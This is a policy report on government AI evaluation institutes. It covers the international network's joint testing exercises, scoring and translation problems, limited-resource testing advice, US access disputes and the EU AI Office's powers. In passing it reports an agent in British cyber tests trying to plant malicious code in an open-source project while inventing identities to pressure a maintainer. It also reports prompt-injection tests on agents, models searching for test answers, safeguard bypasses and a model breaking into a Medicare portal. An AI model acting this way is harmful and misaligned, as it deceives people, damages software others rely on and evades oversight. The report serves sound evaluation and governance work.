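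Only a law can make an unwilling developer cooperate. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission this power over developers of general-purpose models, and Australia's planned law would require independent evaluation. Bradshaw suggested that Australia could also force companies to give the government early access, though they might then release their models late in Australia or not at all.

### The American request to test first

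Most closed frontier models are American, so the US government can interrupt access to them regardless of what a developer has promised abroad. It did so more than once in 2026. In June it blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns and restored access only after weeks of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reported that officials lifted the block's export restrictions after Anthropic agreed to guardrails against misuse of Fable 5's cyber abilities.

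In August the Trump administration was finalising plans for a security review of new models before their release. The review would cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so it would not delay the open models that foreign institutes can download.

In September, Anthropic left Britain's institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time when it withheld Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said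 that the developers were American companies and that this had been US policy for every new frontier model. The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Both companies had launched new models two days before the report, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, so it was already too late to test those before release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give the British institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

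The American position has some merit. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is most dangerous before those weaknesses are fixed, and each extra organisation that holds an unreleased model adds to the risk of a leak. But hospitals in Sydney and Lyon run much of the same software as hospitals in Chicago, so their governments need the warning too. Testing second would be tolerable if it left enough time. If the company releases the model the day after American officials finish, a foreign institute has no useful access before release.

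The reported reversal applied only to Britain. Institutes in Australia, France or South Korea will probably have to wait longer for access than the United States, and perhaps longer than Britain as well. An agreement with the British institute does not protect them from this delay, because Britain cannot share results from tests it was unable to run.

Bradshaw told the inquiry that the Australian agency's access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States" and proposed hosting models in Australia. Chris Crozier, the defence department's chief AI officer, also worried about technology based overseas, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". Local hosting would help if a cable failed or a foreign company switched off its service, but not if the US government stopped the company from sending the next model.

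### What the joint testing exercises covered

Institutes can compare their methods on an open model, without needing an unreleased one. The Network began with a small pilot, described in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second exercise, which tested safeguards in ten languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a third, on AI agents. Adan and colleagues looked for a later published exercise and found none.

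| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for fraud and leaks, two for cyber |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading and multilingual questions | About 700 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model | 156 per language on fraud and leaks, 119 on cyber |
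| Who ran the models | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia for cyber |

Canada and Kenya also took part in the two later exercises, mainly by translating, marking and analysing answers. Australia joined both before it had an institute, using researchers from CSIRO's Data61 for the language tests, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

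### Translation

The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for the language exercise. Safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English, generally by no more than 10 to 15%. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models would give a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation was not enough. Some translated prompts kept English names and so mixed two languages, and others referred to Japanese media figures whom people elsewhere might not know. Rewriting each prompt for local conditions would solve this, but the prompts would then differ slightly, making it harder to compare languages.

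Agents were harder to test because testers had to translate the software tools as well as the instructions. If a translator changes a customer's name in the task but not in the simulated database, the agent cannot find the customer, so it does no harm whether or not it is safe.

Canada's team tested agents with malicious instructions hidden in material that the agents read while doing harmless work. The agents resisted these attacks better in Farsi than in English, but they also failed much more often to operate their tools in Farsi. The team thought the agents were less able to follow the hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A government that saw only the scores would have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi.

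### Scoring

Reading hundreds of answers takes time, so institutes often use another model to mark them. In the agent exercise, people and two of these "judge" models marked the same work. Depending on the language, one judge's marks differed from the people's on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other's on 23 to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. For instance, if an agent began a fraud and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for having started, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

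The definition of a pass was also a problem. An agent passed by refusing a harmful request, ignoring a hidden instruction, or doing a harmless task safely, and it failed if it refused the harmless task. France's team warned that a single pass rate combining these results was extremely difficult to interpret. In its own tests, one model passed 57% of the tasks about leaking private information in French. It passed 92% of those with a hidden malicious instruction, but only 31% of those in which the user openly asked for something harmful. The 92% is the relevant figure for a company worried about attacks on its customer service agent, while a police force worried about criminals needs the 31%.

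The samples were also small. Each language had 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. The published results came from a single run for each model and language.

### Settings, and how they changed one score

Suppose a test asks how much a baker earns from 12 trays of 8 rolls at 50 cents each. A model that can do this sum can still be marked wrong. It might answer "$48.00" when the marking program accepts only "48", or explain each step at such length that it reaches its output limit before it gets to the answer.

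In the pilot, Singapore and the United States gave Llama 3.1 the same eight worked examples before each question in a set of school mathematics problems, but Singapore scored it at 89.9% and the United States at 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how their programs extracted answers and to limits on output length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The correction lowered the model's measured error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%. In a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, the same fault would make the model look safer than it is, because it would understate what the model can do.

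Scores can also differ without anyone making a mistake. On a reading test, Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. The American team had let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions it gave the model. A casual user would get something closer to the British result, but a determined user could get closer to the American one.

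For the cyber tests in the agent exercise, Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia changed one setting at a time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. That may hold only for weaker models, since Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in the British tests of 2026. In the agent exercise, the testers also found that the models had encountered bugs in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed.

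They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. One model became less successful at high temperatures and the other did not. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as E in their analysis but as F in their key findings, so an institute that wants to reuse the result will have to go back to the data.

### INESIA's advice, applied to a team of ten

In 2026 INESIA published the paper *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?* It covers shortages of time, computing power, access and expertise. According to the AI Security Institute, INESIA recommends that evaluators first establish which decision their work will inform, who will make it and which results would change the next step. INESIA also recommends that they start with light tests to see whether further testing is justified, and state the limitations clearly in their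 report.

Take an institute with ten technical staff. A developer has just published the weights of a new model, and the health ministry has to decide whether hospitals must install security updates within three days instead of thirty. The institute could proceed like this:

1. **Settle the decision.** One person asks the ministry what would change its mind. They agree that it will order faster updates if the model can break into systems that earlier open models could not. If the ministry intends to give the order anyway, the institute can spend its time on something else.
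2. **Run a light test.** Two people spend a week on 40 existing cyber exercises, with five attempts at each. Five is a reasonable number because in the joint exercise further attempts did little to reduce the uncertainty. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the 200 attempts would use at most 500 million tokens. That would cost A$5,000 at A$10 per million.
3. **Check the failures.** The same two people read a sample of the failed attempts to make sure that the model, and not the test machine, was at fault. Members of the Network have agreed on the need for such checks even when resources are limited, according to the AI Security Institute.
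4. **Stop or go deeper.** If the model does no better than its predecessors, the team writes a page and stops. If it does better, four people spend three weeks testing it on a simulated hospital network, preferably one they can borrow.
5. **State the limits.** The report to the ministry says whether the simulated network had defenders and how much effort went into the model's instructions.

A team of ten, each working 44 weeks a year, has 440 person-weeks. Forty light tests would take 80 of these and six deeper ones 72, leaving 288. Five engineers spending the year on a new simulation like the British one would use another 220, leaving 68 for language tests, repairs to tools, joint exercises and regulators' questions. An institute of this size can build at most one large test a year, and in many years it should build none.

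Staff need enough skill to recognise when a quick result looks wrong. A senior official told the same inquiry that Australia has hired some of its nationals back from Silicon Valley to work in its institute, according to Information Age.

INESIA's approach has two weaknesses. A light test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because better instructions alone might have raised the score, as they probably did in the American reading test. The team should spend at least a day trying to improve a low result before accepting it. The approach also favours dangers that officials have already thought of. In early 2026, for example, no Australian ministry was likely to be waiting for advice on whether a foreign model still in training might break into a Medicare website. Reserving perhaps a fifth of the team's time for questions the staff choose would help.

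### Do small institutes duplicate Britain's work?

Ten people in Canberra who repeat the British cyber tests on the same model will rarely find anything that Britain's much larger team missed. They also take up the developer's time and, if they test before release, become one more group that has to keep the model secret. On this view, later entrants should send their money or their best people to Britain and read the results.

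The objection is much stronger for designing tests than for running them. The boundary between the two is sometimes blurred, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, but they take very different amounts of work. Repeating an existing test takes days and can expose mistakes. Singapore might never have noticed the fault in its mathematics score if two other institutes had not run the same test.

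The need to test models in more languages is a good reason for more institutes. In the agent exercise, one model passed 24% of tasks in English, 35% in French and about 21% in Farsi, so a tester could not have estimated the other scores by applying a fixed reduction to the English one. Singapore's staff analysed the Hindi results without an Indian institution taking part, so a language does not need its own national institute to be tested. But Hindi was one of the languages in which the automatic judges were least reliable, and an Indian team could have supplied more native speakers to check them.

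Kenya's contribution shows the value of knowing local harms. Its team wrote ten of the exercise's 156 tasks, all on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Some mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service many Kenyans use, and Singapore replaced M-Pesa with Airtel Money for the Hindi version. A British team would have been unlikely to start from M-Pesa, and an English-language test built around bank transfers could miss the frauds Kenyans face. Kenya's share of the tasks was small, though, and it needed other countries to run them.

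Adan and colleagues see this dependence as the main problem. They examined the documented role of each member in all three exercises and found that the leading institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya progressed from marking answers to writing tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Canada, a much richer country, had no documented model runs either, so poverty does not fully explain the pattern. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

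This sovereignty argument grew stronger in September 2026, when a country that relied on Britain for all its testing would have lost its source of early results. But having its own testers would not have given that country access to the new American models either. A country's control over the testing of closed models is always partial, because the tests run on a foreign company's computers.

An institute can have nearly complete control over its tests of open models, and the testing need not cost much. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, kept control of the design, data and publication of its speech recognition benchmark. One of its studies needed only about 20 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which would cost about A$100 at the A$5 an hour assumed for Australia's institute. A ten-person institute could borrow Britain's cyber tests, repeat a few of them each year as a check, and still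 write its own tests for the frauds, languages and public services that Britain has little reason to study.

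## Joining the international network: what membership required and what it gives

A small institute can use other institutes' tests only if they are willing to share them, and the Network is the main place to meet such partners. Its only members are still the nine countries and the European Union that founded it in November 2024. Three of them, Australia, France and Kenya, had not announced an institute when it began. India has since announced one but is not a member.

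### The founding documents

The plan for the Network dates from the Seoul summit of May 2024. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) names eleven signatories: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and said they would try to make their testing methods compatible. Cooperation "may include" sharing information about models' abilities and risks, monitoring AI incidents, writing evaluations together and setting up shared technical resources. The signatories added "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to the more sensitive items.

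The signatories praised the work already under way to create or expand public institutions, including AI safety institutes, but the agreement did not commit them to investing in institutes at home. The UK government told the press the same day that it had "committed" them to launching a network, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) went further, concluding that they had in essence committed to domestic investment in institutes. Australian ministers later spoke of a commitment at Seoul to found an institute, but joining the Network did not require it.

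Members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) describes them as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". They planned to work together on research, testing and guidance, and to include countries at all levels of development. They could choose whether to share the results of their own evaluations. *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (ANSI, 2024) reports that the first agenda covered the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessment for advanced systems.

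Neither document sets out an admission procedure, a fee, a voting rule or a minimum level of skill. Shortly before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) called the Network a gathering of separate bodies, because it had no formal way to judge eligibility or take decisions. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the American think tank CSIS, described members as equals who acted by consensus or opted in to projects. The members do not appear to have published any rules since.

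Governments made voluntary pledges to fund research, and nothing suggests that they had to pledge anything to join. The American trade association SIIA reported that South Korea promised $7.2 million over four years for work on AI-generated content. The US Agency for International Development allocated $3.8 million for AI safety in partner countries.

### What joining required in practice

| | Signed the Seoul statement | Founding member | National institute at the launch |
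|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | No, announced a year later |
| France | Yes | Yes | No, announced two months later |
| Kenya | No | Yes | No, and none known since |
| Germany | Yes | Only through the EU | No, decided on one in June 2026 |
| Italy | Yes | Only through the EU | None known |
| India | No | No | No, announced two months later |

Signing in Seoul was neither required for membership nor enough to secure it. In September 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed Kenya as the last initial member in place of Germany and Italy, according to CSIS. They do not appear to have explained the choice. The EU already represented Germany and Italy, though it also represented France, which got its own seat. Without Kenya, the Network would have had no African member.

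The American hosts invited experts from each member's AI safety institute "or equivalent" government-backed body, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*. They interpreted "equivalent" broadly enough to include the office of Kenya's technology envoy, which is mainly diplomatic. As far as the record shows, membership required an invitation and a government office that could send a representative.

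CSIS wanted future members to show a minimum level of expertise before joining, because each weak member would make working together harder. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would vote and lead working groups, those just starting would take part without a vote, and companies, universities and others could observe. Under that scheme, Australia and Kenya would probably have started without a vote.

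Australia's record is a good argument against a strict entry test. By July 2025, four months before it announced its institute, Australia had co-led the Network's research agenda on AI-generated content with Canada. It had also contributed to both halves of the joint test of AI agents, using experts from the national science agency CSIRO, the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and the University of New South Wales, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Chelle Adamson, an official who attended the Network directors' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, was the department's contact for the new institute in February 2026.

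The department did not list Kenya among the governments present in Vancouver, though Kenya had helped with the agent test published there. One absence proves little, but the Network has also met in San Francisco, San Diego and Seoul, and those trips are harder for an envoy's office than for a ministry with a technical branch.

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute that will work with international partners on common standards, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). If Germany asks for its own seat in the network, the members will have to decide whether and how to admit a newcomer, apparently for the first time.

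### Why India is not a member

No known public record shows that India applied, received an invitation or declined one. India attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement of intent. It was not at the launch as a member, and it was missing from the AI Security Institute's list in July 2026. This appears not to have changed by early December. At least some official advisers want India to take part, since Ravindran's committee proposed in November 2025 that the Indian institute represent the country in the Network.

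Any explanation is therefore conjecture. India had no institute in November 2024, but neither did Kenya or Australia, which both joined. The government might also have been wary of a group led by Western countries. Some of the sceptics Chaudhuri interviewed that year suspected that Western pressure was behind the idea of an institute. But such wariness does not fit India's later behaviour well. The Network's members arranged to meet at the summit that India hosted in February 2026. In November 2026 India joined Australia and eight other countries in a separate US-led declaration on protecting AI infrastructure and supply chains, according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026).

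The simplest explanation for India's absence is that nobody has joined since the launch, and India announced its institute ten weeks too late to be a founder. This would also explain why other countries with an interest in AI safety are missing. The American announcement described the members as "initial", which Adan, Guest and Araujo took as a hint of expansion, but the members have not published a way to apply.

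*The door is open* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, urged the Indian government to use new legislation to set an example for emerging economies. Two weeks later, another opinion article in the same newspaper warned that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the developing world. That has already happened on a small scale, because Network members tested AI agents in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute taking part. India could follow Kenya's example and name an existing office, such as IndiaAI, to represent it before its own institute is fully set up.

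### The new name and the coordinator

The members met again in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. They dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government called this a "re-focus" on the science of measurement and evaluation, so that testing could keep pace with AI. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the aim was to make trust the foundation of progress.

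CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* accepted this explanation and described a move towards rigorous, comparable methods. The news service MLex drew attention to the missing word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Wählisch criticised the earlier renaming of the American institute, in June 2025, because it showed how easily a new administration can redirect such a body. When a body is renamed, its choice of which risks deserve attention can also change.

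The American account of the Network partly supports that worry. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government said it takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promised to keep advocating for US interests in the Network. It did not list protection from dangerous AI among these aims, although it mentioned the American centre's work on the security of AI systems.

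The Network also had a more ordinary reason to change its name, which no longer described its two most experienced members, Britain and the United States. By December 2025 neither had a body called an AI safety institute, and Kenya and the EU had never had one. No public document shows that the United States demanded the new name.

The United States was the Network's first chair. Britain's title is coordinator, a role that seems to consist mostly of organising and drafting and gives it no authority over the other members. The AI Security Institute said in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that it would use its role as coordinator "in 2026" to lead the writing of detailed guidance. The date suggests that the job may rotate, but the members have not said how they will choose the next coordinator.

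### Agreed principles and open questions

The members published their first list of agreed principles on 13 February 2026. They said that evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it, and say so in the report
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its everyday performance, and set up the test to match
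- check the quality of results even when resources are short, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them
- state the uncertainty and make test conditions realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

A statistician would dispute little in the list, but the first joint exercise had shown why the institutes needed it. Three of them had scored the same model differently on the reading test.

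The members did not agree on what evaluators should prioritize, what they should keep secret, how flexible a standard report should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it. They also disagreed about whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Without one, a government may learn that a model scores 80% on a chemistry test and still not know whether to worry. Some participants pointed out that many public benchmark tests are not designed to measure risk.

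Later entrants wrote the first replies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) grew out of a discussion among the directors in San Diego. Canada's institute addressed secrecy, and France's INESIA addressed priorities. The Canadian paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also lists the EU AI Office's safety unit as a contributor to the series. Neither Britain nor the United States is among these four contributors, so a small institute can shape the Network's thinking if it has someone available to write.

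### Using the July 2026 guidance

The Network, since renamed and abbreviated as NAAIMES, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and have a computer mark the answers. Three of its recommendations would help a new institute immediately.

Evaluators usually try several instructions and settings before a model performs well. If they choose the best version using the same questions they report, the score will partly reflect luck. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes. It suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% of the questions for adjusting the test, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. Nobody should look at the final 20–30% until the adjustments are finished.

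An institute with 200 health questions in Swahili could use 4 for a first look, 146 for adjustments and 50 for the result. If the model answers 60% of those 50 correctly, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, which is too wide to compare most models. These proportions are only a starting point, because the number of questions used for adjustments matters more than their share. With 1,000 questions, the institute could still use 150 for preparation and keep 850 for the result, which would reduce the margin to about three points.

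**Check the automatic judge against people.** The Network's members advise comparing a judge model's marks with human marks on a representative sample. They also mention prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses the human marks to correct the judge's score. In its simplest form:

corrected score = judge's score on all answers + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on the sample)

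Suppose the judge passed 70% of 1,000 answers, and doctors then marked 100 of them chosen at random. The judge passed 12 answers that the doctors failed and failed 2 that they passed, so its pass rate on the sample was ten points too high. The corrected score is 60%, with a margin of error of about eight points. The doctors' 100 marks alone would have given a margin of about ten points, so the judge adds only a little precision. A more accurate judge would add more. Because judges make more mistakes in some languages than in others, an institute should check each language separately.

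Evaluators should first run a few questions to find faults cheaply. They should save the model's answers, the judge's marks, all settings, the code version and the name of the company that ran the model, because some providers run compressed copies that perform worse than the original. If an early score is far below the developer's own figure, the institute should check for problems like this before paying for a full run.

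NAAIMES also recommends turning off internet access wherever a test does not need it, since models sometimes search for the answers. A stronger reason came from Britain's cyber tests, where, according to Wählisch, one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

The guidance leaves out much of what governments want to know. It does not cover how to build a test or interpret a result. It also excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. These subjects are closer to the original idea of AI safety than multiple-choice tests are, so their exclusion partly supports the critics of the new name. The members chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, and the members plan to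 cover agents next.

It also leaves a small institute's main problem unsolved. The members could not agree on which steps evaluators should keep when they lack the resources for all of them, or on whether a simplified test still counts as good practice. INESIA's paper helps evaluators choose tests but does not settle how far they may simplify them.

### What membership gives a small institute

Anyone, including non-members such as India, can use the published guidance and the software that members have made public, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Members also help decide what the guidance covers, take part in the joint tests and have regular contact with people who have already solved some of the same problems. Australia's new institute contributed to the guidance, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation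 of large language models* (2026).

A member's influence still depends on what it can contribute. In 2024 CSIS argued that members should have influence in proportion to the money, time and expertise they put in, and that the United States should lead because its companies would feel most of the effects. The Network has no such formal rule, but its members based their first guidance document largely on the published work of the better-equipped institutes. They built it on an American draft and repeatedly refer readers to British and Singaporean documents.

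Membership mostly takes staff time. If two people in a ten-person institute each spend three weeks a year on meetings and drafts, they use six of its 440 working weeks. A joint test takes much longer, particularly if the institute has to translate hundreds of tasks. The work is still worthwhile for most institutes, since designing the same test alone would take longer and give them no other institute's results to compare with their own.

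Membership does not give access to unreleased models. Britain was coordinating the Network in September 2026 when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute, but nothing in the Network's founding documents entitled Britain to object. The US administration reportedly reversed the request in October.

The Network also does not oblige one member to give another its test results. Adan, Guest and Araujo warned that companies might refuse voluntary testing if they knew that ten governments would see the results, and that governments would hesitate to share findings about cyberattacks or weapons. They suggested sharing methods for the most sensitive tests only among institutes that already share intelligence. That would favour Australia and Canada, which have long-standing intelligence ties with Britain and the United States, over Kenya. A member without such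 ties could never see the results that matter most to its security.

Developers do not have to act even on published results. Wählisch notes that companies can mention government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found or how the company responded. Network members could reduce this problem by publishing at least a short summary whenever a company cites their work. They would need the company's agreement before testing, which an institute with little bargaining power might get more easily if all ten members asked for the same terms.

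Some governments want a body with more power. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway headed a call by more than 30 mostly European countries for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and incident reporting. They also proposed exploring a new international institution that could set standards, help verify them and bring states together when models reach certain levels of ability. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supported those three measures but doubted the need for a central institution. Komaitis preferred the way the internet developed, in which separate organisations handle different jobs and common technical standards connect them.

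The Network already looks a little like that. But AI developers can ignore its guidance and still sell their models, whereas internet providers have to follow common standards to connect to everyone else. Developers will need a legal reason to cooperate, and the EU AI Office is the only regulator among the Network's ten members.

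## Working with the EU AI Office: what national institutes in Europe can and cannot do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, has been able to order developers to open general-purpose AI models for testing and to fine those that refuse. INESIA works under the same law but cannot give developers orders, so its influence over frontier models depends largely on the AI Office.

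### Models, systems and who supervises them

The EU AI Act distinguishes models, such as GPT-6 Astra, from the systems that companies build on them, such as chatbots or tools that rank job applicants. Under Article 88, the Commission alone enforces the duties on developers of general-purpose models. Each member state designates "market surveillance authorities" to supervise most systems.

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, changing how supervision is divided between the AI Office and national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office is now the only supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office, rather than a French authority, therefore supervises the chatbot of the French developer Mistral. National authorities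 still supervise AI in medical devices, critical infrastructure, the courts and some other sensitive areas.

| | AI Office | National market surveillance authority | INESIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | Supervises it | Can ask the AI Office for information about it | Can test it if it has access |
| A chatbot from the model's own developer | Supervises it | Can ask the AI Office to investigate | Can test it as a customer would |
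| A hiring tool that another company builds on the model | Supplies information about the model | Supervises it | Can help the authority test it |
| Ordering access to a model | Yes | No | No |
| Taking a product off the market | Models, and the systems it supervises | Other systems | No |

The Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending law, contains no change to Articles 88 to 94, on supervising these models, or to Article 101, on fines. The powers therefore still begin on 2 August 2026.

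The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The French government wanted INESIA to develop tests for these rules. INESIA now has more time to do so, but French companies and regulators have less reason to ask for the tests soon.

### What the AI Office can demand from a developer

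The AI Office usually starts by requesting documents under Article 91. The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out two grounds for testing the model itself. The AI Office can test the model to check whether a developer is meeting its obligations if the documents do not settle the question. It can also do so to investigate "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, even if it has not found the documents inadequate. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

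In July 2026, the European Commission set out the details of its powers in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can demand a model's weights, source code and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off the logs that record what the testers do, which keeps the test questions secret. An institute that relies on voluntary agreements is unlikely to get this much.

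A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model.

These powers have a gap before release, when testing is most useful, because the Act applies to models that a developer puts on the European market. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament in May that Anthropic would come under the office's jurisdiction "in order to operate in the EU", according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A model still in training in California, like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, may be out of the AI Office's reach until its developer offers it in Europe.

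The other limit is staff. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Some of its officials already considered it understaffed in April, before the Omnibus also made it responsible for supervising chatbots and platforms. The Omnibus includes a promise of "adequate resources" for the office but no specific sum.

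The AI Office also does the work of a safety institute, including cybersecurity tests in the Network's exercise on AI agents. Unlike the British or Australian testers, its staff can take a bad result to colleagues who have the power to act on it. This may make developers more guarded, as with Australia's proposed regulator.

### Five ways for INESIA to contribute

The EU AI Act gives national AI safety institutes no role of their own. INESIA can contribute only through channels the EU designed for others, and few of these channels are in regular use.

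INESIA's most natural role is to give French regulators technical help. Its member PEReN already helps digital regulators analyse online services, and an authority that suspects a hiring tool of bias could ask LNE to test it without needing permission from Brussels. Under the AI Act, though, this role is still mostly theoretical. France had not designated its market surveillance authorities by April 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Member State Transposition Status Tracker 2026* (2026), and the high-risk rules they will enforce do not yet apply.

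The Commission appointed a scientific panel of independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities, and can formally warn the office about a dangerous model. Its members serve as individuals, so INESIA cannot join, but an Inria researcher could apply, and INESIA could send the panel its evidence. Member states may have to pay for the panel's advice. When France's own testers already have the skills, it would do better to spend that money on them.

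Article 84 requires the Commission to designate "Union AI testing support structures", laboratories that give independent technical advice to the Commission, the AI Board and national authorities. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 84*. LNE would be an obvious candidate because of its long record of AI evaluations. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any laboratory yet.

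INESIA's members could also work for the Commission under contract. The July regulation allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call or a public tender, or directly from the scientific panel. INESIA cannot sign a contract, so LNE or Inria would have to apply. There is no public sign that either has done so.

The independence rules could cause problems for a testing laboratory such as LNE, which tests products for paying customers, some of which may be AI companies. The Commission has to consider any contract an expert has had with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Even an agreement that gives an institute early access to a model might count, in which case the experts who know the model best would face the most scrutiny. The regulation does not automatically exclude such experts, but the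 Commission should say early on how it will treat access agreements that involve no payment.

INESIA and the AI Office have a clear record of joint work only in the Network, but nothing they agree there binds developers.

### Spain's agency and Italy's choice

Spain's government created the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) by decree in 2023 to inspect AI systems and penalise companies that break the rules. In April 2026, Agent Liability EU still listed Spain's formal designations under the EU AI Act as awaiting final adoption.

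A designated authority can make two requests of the AI Office that INESIA cannot. If it suspects that a chatbot under the office's supervision breaks the law, it can ask the office to investigate, and the office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. If the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside, it can ask the office to enforce access to that information. The office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant.

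If a Spanish hiring tool built on an American model ranks women lower and the tool's maker blames the model, AESIA can use the second request to find out through the AI Office what the model's developer knew about the bias. INESIA could demonstrate the bias just as well, but a French authority would have to make the request. Neither body can order the American developer to give it access to the model.

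A 2025 law made Italy's national cybersecurity agency both market surveillance authority and the country's contact point. France could do the same with ANSSI, which is a member of INESIA. This would give ANSSI a formal channel to the AI Office, but it would also make developers warier of a joint testing team that included ANSSI.

### A dangerous model, from discovery to action

ANSSI and LNE might find, for example, that a particular set of instructions gets past the safeguards of an American model already on sale in Europe, and that the model then takes over a simulated hospital network in 6 of 10 attempts.

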